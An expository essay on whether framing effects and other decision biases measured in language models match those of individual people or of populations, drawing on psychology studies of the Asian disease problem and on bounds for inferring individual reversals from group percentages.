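# Whether a language model's decision biases resemble those of one person or of a simulated population

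## The question and the terms it needs

A decision bias is a regular tendency for choices to depend on something that should not matter, such as whether a doctor gives the odds of surviving an operation or the odds of dying from it. Psychologists have measured such biases in people for about half a century. Researchers have recently given the same problems to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have reported similar biases. Psychologists usually give a choice problem to many people, who each answer it once, whereas researchers who study a model usually give the problem to that one model many times. If 70 of 100 people take the cautious option, and one model gives the cautious option in 70 of 100 answers, papers then compare the two 70 percent figures as if they measured the same thing.

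The human figure doesn't show how consistently each person chooses. Perhaps 70 people firmly prefer caution, 30 firmly prefer to gamble, and all of them would answer the same way next week. Or perhaps all 100 are undecided, and each would take the cautious option about seven times in ten. One answer per person cannot distinguish these cases. The model's figure comes from a single system that gives both answers. But that system learned from text by a very large number of people, so its mixed answers might reflect disagreement among them rather than any one writer's indecision. The question is therefore whether a model's biases resemble those of one person or those of a simulated population.

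Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave the same four problems to language models and people. Each problem offered a sure option and a gamble, worded by either what would be saved or what would be lost. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 answered each version 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and 198 students at Pennsylvania State University answered each of the four problems once. Both groups could also read cards with background details before choosing. With no cards, the models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points more often under the "saved" wording. In student decisions made after reading at most one card, the difference was 19 points. Chandramouli and Gernand call the human comparison exploratory, and it is also flawed because the students, unlike the models, saw each topic in only one wording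 and always answered the "saved" problems first.

The margins of error for the two figures reflect different sources of variation. The students' margin comes from resampling whole people, keeping each person's four decisions together, so it covers how the result might have varied with other students. A model's margin comes from resampling single answers, so it covers what might have changed if the same model had answered again.

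Some work pools answers across models as well. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models each answered a voting problem 20 times under each of two logically equivalent wordings. One option received 4.3 percent of answers under the first wording and 68.8 percent under the second. The pooled 68.8 percent could arise if every model chose that option in about 14 of its 20 answers, or if about 56 models chose it every time and the rest never did. The paper reports that sensitivity to wording varied considerably between model families, which rules out a uniform 14 in 20 but leaves most other distributions possible.

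### The disease problem

Most of this research grew out of one problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. A separate group read the same story, but was told that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would.

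Saving 200 of 600 people means the other 400 die, so the two sure options are the same, and so are the two gambles. On average, every programme leaves 200 people alive. Yet 72 percent of the first group chose the sure option under the first wording, compared with 22 percent of the second group under the second wording.

A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words, typically as gains or as losses. It matters for theories of rational choice because they require what Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, calls description invariance. Under this requirement, a person's preference between two options should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the person reads. Because the descriptions must be equivalent, Kühberger separates the disease problem from cases in which a new description brings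 up a different consideration, as when one politician presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another presents it as government spending. A voter can respond differently to those two speeches without being inconsistent.

The usual measure of the effect is the *framing gap*:

framing gap = share choosing the sure option under gain wording − share choosing it under loss wording

The gap between the 1981 groups is 50 percentage points. A researcher can compute such a gap by comparing two shares, without asking the same person twice. A *frame reversal* occurs when one chooser takes the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other. To observe one, the researcher must put both wordings to the same chooser, which the 1981 experiment did not do. If a model answers the gain wording in one conversation and the loss wording in another, both answers come from the same system,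 but neither conversation contains any trace of the other. Whether opposite answers amount to a reversal depends on whether the two conversations count as one chooser.

Besides framing, decision biases include the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with a plan because of money already spent on it. One person may change their choice whenever the wording changes but readily abandon a bad investment, while another does the opposite. A *bias profile* describes how strongly a chooser or group shows each of several biases. A group's profile, calculated from shares, may not match that of any of its members.

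### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a token as roughly three and a half English characters for its own models. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. If the text is the disease problem followed by a request to answer with a single letter, the model might give "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3, and the answer is a single draw from those probabilities. Asking 100 times and counting the letters is a slow way to estimate the 0.7, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

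*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The model first gives each token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities at temperature T as follows:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T))

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more heavily, and close to 0 the software nearly always takes the likeliest one, although Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at 0. Temperature therefore affects the size of the framing gap. If a model at temperature 1 gives the sure option a probability of 0.8 under gain wording and 0.4 under loss wording, the gap is 40 points. It grows to about 63 points at temperature 0.5 and to 100 points close to 0. A model with probabilities of 0.9 and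 0.6 has a gap of 30 points at temperature 1 but none close to 0, because the sure option is the likelier answer under both wordings. Human respondents have no temperature setting, so any comparison of their gap with a model's depends in part on the temperature the researcher chose, which was 1 in Chandramouli and Gernand's study.

A *run* is one answer from a model in a fresh conversation with no memory of earlier answers. Within a conversation, a model computes each token from text that includes its earlier replies, so those replies can influence its answer when a question is repeated. Starting a fresh conversation removes this influence. A person who hears the disease problem many times, by contrast, remembers the earlier times and may be bored or anxious to seem consistent.

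A single weighted draw describes models that answer immediately. Many recent models write out their reasoning first, so one run involves hundreds or thousands of draws, and the final letter depends on the reasoning before it. The share of "A" answers is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have produced. Researchers also have less control over these models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model accepts a temperature setting and returns its token probabilities only when the user has switched reasoning off; the older GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini do neither. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request with a temperature setting can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and users cannot turn off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, released a month earlier. Chandramouli and Gernand fixed the temperature and switched off reasoning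 in the one model that needed it, a procedure that nobody could copy exactly on Opus 5.5.

The probabilities depend on all the text so far, so a few added words can change them a great deal. A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as a 58-year-old woman in rural Georgia who votes Republican. It changes the probability of each answer without changing the model itself.

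The model's stage of training also matters. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Given the disease problem, it may produce an answer, a second exam question or a paragraph from a psychology textbook, since all of these follow such a passage somewhere in the text it learned from. *Instruction tuning*, used here for all the later training, turns a base model into an assistant that replies to what the user asked. In one common method, people rank sample answers and the model is then trained towards the kind they ranked highly. The assistant is easier to question, but tuning can also narrow its answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how models choose a number from 30 integers before and after tuning. Before tuning, Google's small model gemma-3-4b spread its probability fairly evenly over the 30 numbers; afterwards it put almost all of it on one. A hundred runs of the tuned model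 would therefore look like one person repeating the same answer, rather than the more crowd-like spread of answers the base model would give.

### Silicon samples and human units

A *silicon sample* is a set of model answers, usually produced under many persona prompts, that researchers use in place of human respondents. A pollster might take the age, region and party of 1,000 real survey participants, write a persona prompt for each, and collect one answer per prompt. The result looks like a table of survey data, with one row per "respondent", but every row came from the same model. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) raises the worry that simulated participants, unlike real ones, all share one body of knowledge. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) advise psychologists to check a model against human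 answers in every new application.

Checking against human answers requires deciding which human answers. The *human unit* is the human entity with which someone compares a model, and there are five candidates:

- A person at one moment, such as a shopper at the till who has to say now whether she wants the extended warranty.
- A person over time, such as the same shopper over a year of purchases, who buys the warranty on some days and refuses it on others.
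- An average, such as a restaurant's online rating of 3.7 stars, which no diner ever gave.
- A population, such as all the voters of a town on election day, with every disagreement among them left in.
- An organised group, such as a jury, whose members may start far apart but have to return one verdict under fixed rules.

A model can match one of these and miss another. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that the earliest simulations aimed at populations and only later ones at individuals. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports that models tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical answers and leaving out much of the variation among real people. Such a model could match the average well but the population poorly. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that improving predictions for individuals does not reliably improve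 predictions for the population. In one of its tests, on media habits, giving the model more information about each person made its individual predictions less accurate but brought the predicted population closer to the real one, because errors about different people had begun to cancel out.

The choice of unit also affects a dispute about *goal coherence*, the degree to which choices fit one stable set of preferences across wordings, occasions and tasks. Some argue that a model has no real goals if its choices depend on wording. Others reply that people's choices depend on wording too, and nobody denies that people have goals. Kühberger's reading of the human evidence would support this reply, since he takes framing effects as a sign of adaptive thinking rather than simple irrationality. But if the reply is about individuals, it needs evidence that they reverse their choices when the wording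 changes. A large framing gap in a population is not enough, because many of its members may never reverse. If the reply is about populations, it is far from clear that a population has goals in the sense that a person does. A jury or a company has rules for reaching a single decision, but a set of separate model runs has none unless somebody adds them.

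## What a framing effect in a group shows about its members

In the disease problem, 72 percent of 152 students took the sure option under the "saved" wording, and 22 percent of 155 other students took it under the "die" wording. Each student saw only one wording, so the reversal that Tversky and Kahneman reported was in the majority choice, not in any individual's.

These figures do not show which students the wording affected. A student who took the sure option under the "saved" wording might have taken it under the "die" wording too, in which case the wording made no difference to her. Yet Kühberger, for instance, rounds the figures to about 75 percent in each group who chose as predicted, and writes that these participants, who would include her, showed the effect while the remaining 25 percent did not.

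### What the two percentages imply

If each student had an answer to both wordings, including the one she never saw, she might take the sure option both times, take the gamble both times, or switch between them. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, holds that people tend to be cautious about gains and to take risks to avoid losses. The expected switch is therefore to take the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

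The two percentages limit how common this reversal can be. Under gain wording 28 percent gambled, so they cannot be expected reversers. Nor can the 22 percent who took the sure option under loss wording. Even if these two sets of people do not overlap at all, they make up only 50 percent of the population, and everyone else must reverse as expected. At the other extreme, an expected reverser has to take the sure option under gain wording, and only 72 percent did. So:

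0.72 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.50 ≤ share reversing as expected ≤ min(0.72, 0.78) = 0.72

The same reasoning works for any two properties. If a share p of a population has one and a share q has the other, then:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(p, q)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The lower limit is zero when p and q add up to less than 1, because the two properties then need not overlap. Tightening either limit requires further information, because some possible population sits exactly at each.

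The calculation treats 72 and 78 percent as facts about the same people, although they come from different groups. This is reasonable if respondents were assigned at random, because the groups then differ only by chance, and the second group's answers are a fair estimate of how the first group would have answered the second wording. The 1981 article mentions "a second group of respondents" but doesn't state how students were placed in it. If most of the first group had come from Stanford and most of the second from British Columbia, part of the gap could be a difference between universities.

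Sampling error also makes these limits uncertain. With about 150 people per group, the standard error of the gap is roughly 5 percentage points, so the lower limit could plausibly be anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. An earlier technical report, *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980), gave 76 and 13 percent for nearly the same problem, which would put the limits at 63 and 76 percent.

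The framing gap has a simple relation to reversals. Those who take the sure option under gain wording are the people who always take it plus the expected reversers. Those who take it under loss wording are the people who always take it plus anyone who reverses the other way. Subtracting one from the other gives:

framing gap = share reversing as expected − share reversing the other way

A gap of 50 points therefore means that 50 percent reverse as expected only if nobody reverses the other way.

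### Three populations with the same percentages

Each of the populations below would produce exactly the 1981 result.

| Population | Sure both times | Reverses as expected | Reverses the other way | Gambles both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half respond to the wording, half never do | 22% | 50% | 0% | 28% |
| Identical people, all undecided | 16% | 56% | 6% | 22% |
| Nearly everyone responds to the wording | 0% | 72% | 22% | 6% |

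In the first population, half the people have a firm preference that no rewording would shift, and the other half reliably follow the wording.

In the second population, nobody has a firm preference. Each person takes the sure option with a probability of 0.72 under gain wording and 0.22 under loss wording, and each answer is an independent draw. The chance of an expected reversal is then 0.72 × 0.78, or 56 percent, and the chance of the opposite one is 0.28 × 0.22, or 6 percent. But about 40 percent of these people would also change their answer if they were asked the gain version twice, with no memory of the first time. A person's switch between the two wordings would therefore be weak evidence that the wording caused it.

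Separate runs of one language model resemble this second population, since each is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. A model that gave the sure option a probability of 0.72 under one wording and 0.22 under the other would reproduce the 1981 percentages over many runs. But the students could have been any of the three populations, or something in between, so the match would not show that the model resembled a typical student or that it simulated a group of different students.

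In the third population, 22 percent of people gamble for gains and play safe with losses, and there is some evidence that such people exist. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) describes an earlier experiment that asked participants how they understood the numbers in the sure option. Those who read "200" as "at least 200" showed the usual framing effect, those who read it as exactly 200 showed none, and a minority who read it as "at most 200" showed the reverse effect. The share of such people in the disease problem is probably lower than 22 percent, but it would be rash to assume it is zero.

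That experiment also makes it harder to call people inconsistent when their choice changes with the wording. If they read the numbers as minimums, "at least 200 people will be saved" and "at least 400 people will die" describe different outcomes, so they can change their choice without contradicting themselves. For this reason, Mandel and Kapler added "exactly" to both versions of a similar problem about a failing investment and randomly assigned each participant to one version.

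Mandel and Kapler then classified each participant from a single answer. Participants counted as "frame susceptible" if they took the sure option under gain wording or the gamble under loss wording. Among 190 students and 316 online workers, Mandel and Kapler found no significant link between this label and several measures of thinking style, such as how much people enjoy hard thinking. But in the first population in the table, 72 percent of the gain group and 78 percent of the loss group would be labelled susceptible, when only 50 percent of each group are. About a third of the people labelled susceptible would have given the same answer under either wording. Mislabelling on this scale would make any real link with thinking style harder to detect, so the null result is less informative than it would normally be with samples of this size.

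### Small gaps and cancelling reversals

The 1981 gap was unusually large, and we can infer much less about individuals from a smaller one. Suppose 55 percent of one group take the sure option under gain wording and 45 percent of another take it under loss wording. In a large enough experiment, this 10-point gap would count as a clear framing effect. Yet it could come from a population in which the wording doesn't affect nine people in ten, because 45 percent always take the sure option, 45 percent always gamble, and only the remaining 10 percent switch from the sure option to the gamble under loss wording.

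The same 55 and 45 percent could also come from a population in which everyone reverses their choice when the wording changes, 55 percent in the expected direction and 45 percent in the other. The two kinds of reversal nearly cancel, leaving the 10-point difference. With 50 percent in both groups, they could cancel completely, and a researcher would find no framing effect even though every person's choice depended on the wording.

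The percentages choosing each option matter as well as the gap between the two wordings. Mandel and Kapler imagine an experiment in which 90 percent take the sure option under gain wording and 75 percent take it under loss wording. Only 25 percent gamble under loss wording, so at most 25 percent can be expected reversers. In the example with 55 and 45 percent, the gap is smaller but the upper limit is 55 percent. Readers can't work out this limit if researchers publish only the gap.

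Later research on the disease problem has found gaps well below 50 points. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies using similar problems, in which 63 percent took the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss. If those pooled figures described one population, between 22 and 59 percent of its members would switch from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changed from gains to losses. He also cites a large 2022 project that varied the topic, the amounts and the probabilities, and found an average gap of about 26 points. These gaps imply that at least roughly a quarter of people respond to the wording. The share could be much higher, but the gaps don't show that it is a majority.

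### A case where the joint answers are known

Experiments that give the same person both wordings can count reversals directly, though the person may notice the repetition. Tversky and Kahneman did not publish such counts for the disease problem, but a note to their 1981 article gives individual answers to some related choices about money. These answers can be used to check how much the group percentages leave out about individuals.

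In one problem, 205 people chose between a sure $30 and an 80 percent chance of $45. In another, the same people chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. Both probabilities in the second problem are a quarter of those in the first. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, anyone who prefers the $30 option in one problem should prefer it in the other. Although the two problems are different gambles, the bounds are calculated the same way as for two wordings of one gamble.

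In the first problem 54 percent took the sure $30, and in the second 76 percent took the chance of $45. Based on these percentages, the share who did both could be anything from 30 to 54 percent. The individual counts show that it was 41 percent, or 85 people. Another 24 people, 12 percent, switched in the opposite direction. More than half the respondents therefore violated the theory, although the group shifted by only 30 points. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that prospect theory predicts a shift in group data here but does not predict that every individual will reverse their choice.

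Even the individual counts don't show whether these people had firm preferences. If each person's two answers were unrelated, the expected share choosing the sure $30 and then the chance of $45 would be 0.54 × 0.76, which is also 41 percent. Identical, undecided people would produce that figure, but so would people with firm preferences if their preferences in the two problems were unrelated.

### Averages that describe nobody

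The psychologist William Estes described the general problem in 1956, before research on framing, in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data*. If ten pupils each go from always failing at a task to always succeeding in a single step, but on ten different days, the class average climbs gradually even though no pupil learned gradually. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives a similar example. As problems get harder, the error rates of five people of different ability rise at the same rate, but the average of their five curves looks nothing like any of them.

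Choices can mislead in the same way. The majority answers to several problems may fit the pattern a theory predicts even if no one gave that whole pattern of answers. In *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (2017), Regenwetter and Robinson argue that decision researchers often overlook this. They criticise three common practices that can favour a theory about individuals even when few individuals fit it: adding up all the choices that agree with the theory, across people and problems; comparing the theory with what most people chose in each problem; and counting the problems in which two conditions differ significantly in the predicted direction.

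Regenwetter and Robinson connect these practices with two fallacies: composition (wrongly inferring something about a whole from its parts) and sweeping generalisation (wrongly applying a general statement to particular cases). They add that replication cannot correct either. For example, Kühberger mentions a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries that included the disease problem. A sample of that size almost eliminates sampling error, but if each person answers only one wording, the gap between the lower and upper limits on reversal remains.

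In their published reply, *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, Hertwig and Pleskac (2018) accept that the problem is serious but defend simplification as part of science. They point out that prospect theory, which remains the leading descriptive theory of risky choice, grew out of majority choices in a small set of problems. They also warn that a model flexible enough to capture every fluctuation in a person's choices may predict that person's next choice badly. Pooled data can also support the right conclusion. Earlier researchers had concluded from pooled choices that people give rare events too much weight when they read the probabilities and too little when they learn them by experience. Regenwetter and Robinson reanalysed three data sets, allowing for differences between people, and found strong evidence for the same conclusion.

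In their rejoinder, *The construct-behavior gap revisited* (2019), Regenwetter and Robinson complain that this reply hardly touched their main point, which was about logic. Their complaint seems fair, because although a simplified theory can be useful and even correct, the fact that it predicts majority choices is not evidence that it describes most individuals.

The difficulty grows when researchers combine several biases into one picture of how people decide. In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang calculated the smallest and largest share of people who could show each of twelve effects from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. One effect, a version of a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, rested on majorities of 82 and 83 percent in two problems, so between 65 and 99 percent of people could have shown the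 inconsistency in one direction or the other. Their manuscript gives 77 percent as the largest share who could show all twelve effects, but the row behind that figure does not follow from their method, which gives 85 percent. The correction does not affect their finding that everybody could be an exception to at least one effect, even if every effect were as common as the percentages allow. In that case, the group's combined biases would describe none of its members.

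Kellen (2021), in *Behavioral decision research is not a Linda problem*, replies that group effects are a legitimate basis for rejecting an accepted theory and proposing a new one. He also says that people may sometimes answer by mistake. In another example from the same manuscript, 57 percent of people appeared to show a combination of effects. Kellen calculates that the true share would be 68 percent if everyone erred 30 percent of the time. In their *Reply to Commentaries*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang accept the calculation but answer that an error rate of 70 percent would lower the share to about a third. Kellen's example is better on this point, because it is hard to see why people would give the wrong answer more often than the right one. However, he does not show that the combination is common in general.

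Kellen's defence works for the disease problem if the claim is only that some people's choices depend on wording. Given random assignment, at least half the students would have chosen differently under the other description, so not everybody is consistent. This also gives some support to the reply, on behalf of language models, that wording sways people too. But we cannot tell from the 1981 data which students would have chosen differently, whether they would have reversed again a week later, or whether the same people would have been swayed in a different problem.

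## How people differ in their biases, and how one person varies

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both wordings of the disease problem. Each student answered one wording first and the other about 50 minutes later, after a series of unrelated tasks. The order was random. LeBoeuf and Shafir also renamed the programmes from A and B to Omega and Gamma, so that students would not recognise the problem from the labels.

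Of these students, 72 percent chose the same programme both times, about 21 percent reversed in the expected direction, and about 7 percent reversed the other way. LeBoeuf and Shafir add that Frisch (1993) and Stanovich and West (1998) found similar proportions. So most people seem to give the same answer when they see the disease problem twice.

### What the first answer does to the second

The 21 percent is probably too low, though, as an estimate of how many people would reverse if they came to each wording fresh. The students' first answers form an ordinary experiment on two separate groups, in which 25 percent gambled under gain wording and 57 percent under loss wording. By the bounds in the previous section, this 32-point gap means that at least 32 percent would reverse as expected if neither answer affected the other, compared with the 21 percent who did.

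The gap over all the answers was 21 − 7 = 14 points. Half of these were first answers, with a gap of 32 points, and half were second answers, so the gap among the second answers must have been about −4 points. On their second answer, students reading the loss wording were no more likely to gamble than students reading the gain wording.

The wording still affected the students' second answers, but their tendency to repeat their first answers nearly cancelled the effect. Most of those who read the loss wording second had already chosen the sure option under the gain wording, and many of them stayed with it. If every student had repeated the earlier answer, the gap among second answers would have been −32.

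LeBoeuf and Shafir explain the second pull by a wish to be consistent. A person who notices that two descriptions are of the same problem may bring her second answer into line with her first. They also measured the students' *need for cognition*, a questionnaire score for how much somebody enjoys effortful thinking. In the half with higher scores, 79 percent gave consistent answers to the disease problem, against 65 percent in the half with lower scores. But the wording swayed the first answers of both halves equally. The higher scorers were better at not contradicting themselves afterwards, and LeBoeuf and Shafir call their consistency "an artifact of sorts".

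A person who notices that two descriptions present the same choice, and answers both the same way, meets rational choice theory's requirement of consistency. It is better to separate two questions about her: what she would choose if she saw only one of the descriptions, and whether she would knowingly treat them differently. The first is closer to what researchers measure in a language model, since a fresh run has no earlier answer to be consistent with.

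Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, looked into the second. She had 31 psychology students answer nine pairs of problems, then showed them both versions of a pair and asked whether people should treat the two situations the same way. On the disease problem 65 percent had responded differently to the two versions, but only 10 percent thought that they ought to. (The students answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so a move from 3 to 4 counted as a different response. The 65 percent is therefore not a count of reversals and shouldn't be set beside the 28 percent at Princeton.)

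Other pairs gave quite different results. One described a person who develops tennis elbow and asked how often the student would still play over the next six months. In one version, the student had paid $300 to join a club. This is a standard test of the sunk-cost effect, and 77 percent of the students gave different answers to the two versions. Most of them also said that the payment ought to make a difference. An economist would call both this result and the earlier one biases, but the students rejected only the earlier one.

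Seeing both wordings does not always shrink the effect as much as it did at Princeton. Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, told 96 Paris students that they had 50 euros and could either keep part of it for certain or gamble the whole sum. They described the sure option as either an amount kept or an amount lost. Each student made four choices, one for each combination of wording and chance of winning (30 or 70 percent), and a quarter of the students started with each combination.

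When the chance of winning was 70 percent, 29 percent of students gambled on their first choice under gain wording and 79 percent under loss wording, a gap of 50 points. Across all the students' choices, the figures were 43 and 74 percent, a gap of 31 points. That looks like the same kind of shrinkage, but the first choices came from only 24 students per group, so a drop of that size could be chance. When the chance of winning was 30 percent, the wording made no significant difference in either the first choices or all choices together. So whether a person counts as prone to framing may depend on the odds in the problem she gets.

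Anderson, Fairley and colleagues (2021), in *No group differences in Traditional Economics Measures of loss aversion*, gave both versions of a life-and-death problem to 44 adults with bipolar disorder and 28 without, in a single online survey. Overall, 36 percent gambled under gain wording and 67 percent under loss wording, so at least 22 of the 72 people (31 percent) must have switched in the expected direction, gambling only under loss wording. That minimum is higher than the 21 percent observed at Princeton, even though these people answered both versions in one sitting. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched, but Anderson and colleagues calculate that samples of this size had only about a 13 percent chance of detecting a small difference.

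It is unclear why the gap persisted more here. Princeton students may be unusually alert to a repeated question, or people filling in a survey at home may read it less closely.

### Many choices from each person

One way to avoid the problem of memory is to hide the matching versions among many similar choices. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, gave 262 people online a long series of choices about diseases, varying the number of patients and the odds of survival. The series included 32 pairs of test choices, and the two choices in each pair differed only in wording. People had five seconds for each choice.

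On average, a person's choice changed with the wording in 35 percent of the pairs. People gambled in 34.5 percent of the gain problems and 45.8 percent of the loss problems, a framing gap of only 11.3 points. Since this gap equals the share of pairs that changed in the direction the theory predicts minus the share that changed in the opposite direction, about 23 percent of pairs must have changed as predicted and about 12 percent, roughly a third of all changes, the other way.

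Wyszynski and Diederich also report a laboratory experiment in which 43 students changed their choice in 67 percent of cases, but this figure is hard to interpret, so the online figure is safer to use. The students' 384 test choices make 192 matched pairs, but the average count of 43.2 changes is 67 percent of 64, not of 192. The problems came in near-identical triplets, with 19, 20 or 21 patients for example, and counting each triplet once gives a total of 64. If a single mismatch was enough to make a triplet inconsistent, 67 percent overstates how often these students changed their choice.

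The online participants varied widely in how often they changed their choice. Some never changed it, and at least one changed it in all 32 pairs. If everyone had had the same 35 percent chance of changing on each pair, the standard deviation of the number of changes per person would have been about 2.7. It was 10, which is too large for chance alone to explain, so people differed in their tendency to change.

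The count does not measure susceptibility to wording, though. A person who always chooses the safe option scores zero whether or not the wording affects her, because she never comes close enough to gambling for the wording to change her choice. Someone who clicks at random without reading the questions scores about 16.

Wyszynski and Diederich's statistical model implies that, for one kind of problem with a low chance of survival, a typical participant gambled about 30 percent of the time under loss wording and 17 percent under gain wording. The figures are 82 and 69 percent for somebody one standard deviation bolder, and 4 and 2 percent for somebody one standard deviation more cautious. The model assumes that wording influences all three equally strongly, yet loss wording raises the cautious person's gambling rate by 2 percentage points and the others' by 13. Differences in general boldness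 were also far larger than the effect of wording.

People may differ in how they reach a decision as well as in how bold they are. Kühberger describes a 2023 study by Huizenga and colleagues that turned four explanations of framing into formal models and tested them against one another. Most people's choices fitted a hybrid of several of these models. A population may therefore be hard to sort into people who follow prospect theory and people who don't.

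### Whether a person has a stable bias profile

If susceptibility to framing is a lasting trait, people who show a large effect on one test should show a large effect on another. Zhen and Yu (2016), in *All framing effects are not created equal*, checked this with the two most common tests. One uses written stories like the disease problem. The other, popular in brain-imaging and genetic research, offers people a sum of money and has them choose whether to keep part of it or gamble, much like the task in Paris. Each test had a gain version and a loss version, and Zhen and Yu analysed the answers of 151 young adults.

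All four versions produced a clear framing effect on average. But the correlation between the two tests in their usual forms, stories about losses and gambles about gains, was only 0.056. When Zhen and Yu combined the gain and loss versions of each test, the correlation rose only to 0.167, which means that a person's score on one test accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in scores on the other.

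Zhen and Yu conclude that the tests have low convergent validity, meaning that two supposed measures of the same thing fail to agree. Another possibility is that neither test measures individuals precisely enough to agree with any other measure. A person's score is the difference between two percentages, each based on a limited number of answers, so scores would vary by chance even if everyone were equally susceptible. The maximum chance variation can be calculated from the number of answers, and the actual variation from the published effect sizes.

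| Test | Answers per wording | Average framing gap | Standard deviation of people's scores | Most that chance alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, gains | 32 | 10.6 points | 12.3 points | 12.5 points |
| Gambles, losses | 32 | 12.3 points | 14.4 points | 12.5 points |
| Stories, gains | 8 | 9.6 points | 23.7 points | 25 points |
| Stories, losses | 8 | 11.0 points | 26.4 points | 25 points |

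The last column assumes that everybody was evenly torn on every problem, which can't be right, so the real contribution of chance was smaller. Still, a large part of the differences between people on these tests could be luck. Noise of this kind limits how high a correlation can go:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If both tests had a reliability of 0.25, their scores would correlate at only 0.25 even if they measured exactly the same trait. Scores on different versions of the same test were also weakly correlated, at 0.164 between gain and loss gambles and 0.178 between gain and loss stories. Noisy scores could explain these weak correlations, but so could a susceptibility to framing that changes with the subject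 matter. Either way, a researcher can't use one of these scores to tell which of two people is more prone to framing.

LeBoeuf and Shafir's data allow a similar check across different problems. Their students also voted twice between two candidates. The candidates' policies stayed the same, but the description changed which one represented the status quo. On this problem 38 percent of students were inconsistent, compared with 28 percent on the disease problem. If the two inconsistencies were independent, about 11 percent of students (0.38 × 0.28) would be inconsistent on both, and 9 percent were. Reversing on the disease problem therefore did not help predict reversing on the vote. However, with only one pair of answers per problem, a modest link could easily go undetected.

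The case for a general proneness to bias rests largely on tests of thinking, such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* lists research that links scores on it with framing effects, base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). These links give some reason to expect the biases to occur in the same people, but the support is weak. If test scores correlated at 0.3 with each of two biases that had nothing else in common, the biases would correlate with each other at only 0.09.

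For framing in particular, even the link with thinking style is doubtful. In another experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 students up to seven problems, each in one wording, and measured how often each student chose the option that the wording was expected to favor. The average was 63 percent, compared with 50 percent if wording had no influence, and the correlation between students' scores and their need for cognition was 0.02. Asking students to justify their choices did not reduce the framing effect.

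Wyszynski and Diederich found no significant correlation between the number of changed choices and any of five scales of thinking and risk style, in the laboratory or online. A taste for risk went with a larger framing gap among the students but a smaller one online. Online, people who described themselves as open-minded thinkers also had a larger gap, the opposite of what theory predicts. Kühberger concludes that the literature as a whole shows no consistent relationship.

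LeBoeuf and Shafir's distinction helps explain the disagreement. Stanovich and West found that people of higher cognitive ability were less prone to the framing effect, but they gave both versions to the same people and, as LeBoeuf and Shafir point out, did not report the first answers separately. If the link with thinking depends on noticing the repetition, it should weaken when the repetition is harder to spot. In *A New Look at Framing Effects* (2002), Levin, Gaeth and colleagues gave 102 people the two wordings a week apart, and according to LeBoeuf and Shafir, need for cognition made no difference to how consistent people were. Wyszynski and Diederich mixed their pairs in with dozens of similar problems and also found no link. So thinking style may predict how well people keep track of their own answers but have little to do with how strongly the wording affects them.

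The evidence for a personal bias profile is therefore weak. People clearly differ in boldness, but the usual tests are too noisy to settle whether they also differ in a lasting way in how much wording affects them, or whether people prone to one bias are prone to others.

### Variation within one person

Some people who reversed their answers might have changed them even if the wording had stayed the same. Frisch's results hint at how common this might be. One of her pairs of questions described petrol prices as either a discount for cash or a surcharge for credit. The average answers were almost identical, 3.0 and 3.2 on the ten-point scale, and no student thought that people should treat the two versions differently, yet 23 percent gave different answers. The wording may have moved some of these students in opposite directions, but ordinary inconsistency is the simpler explanation.

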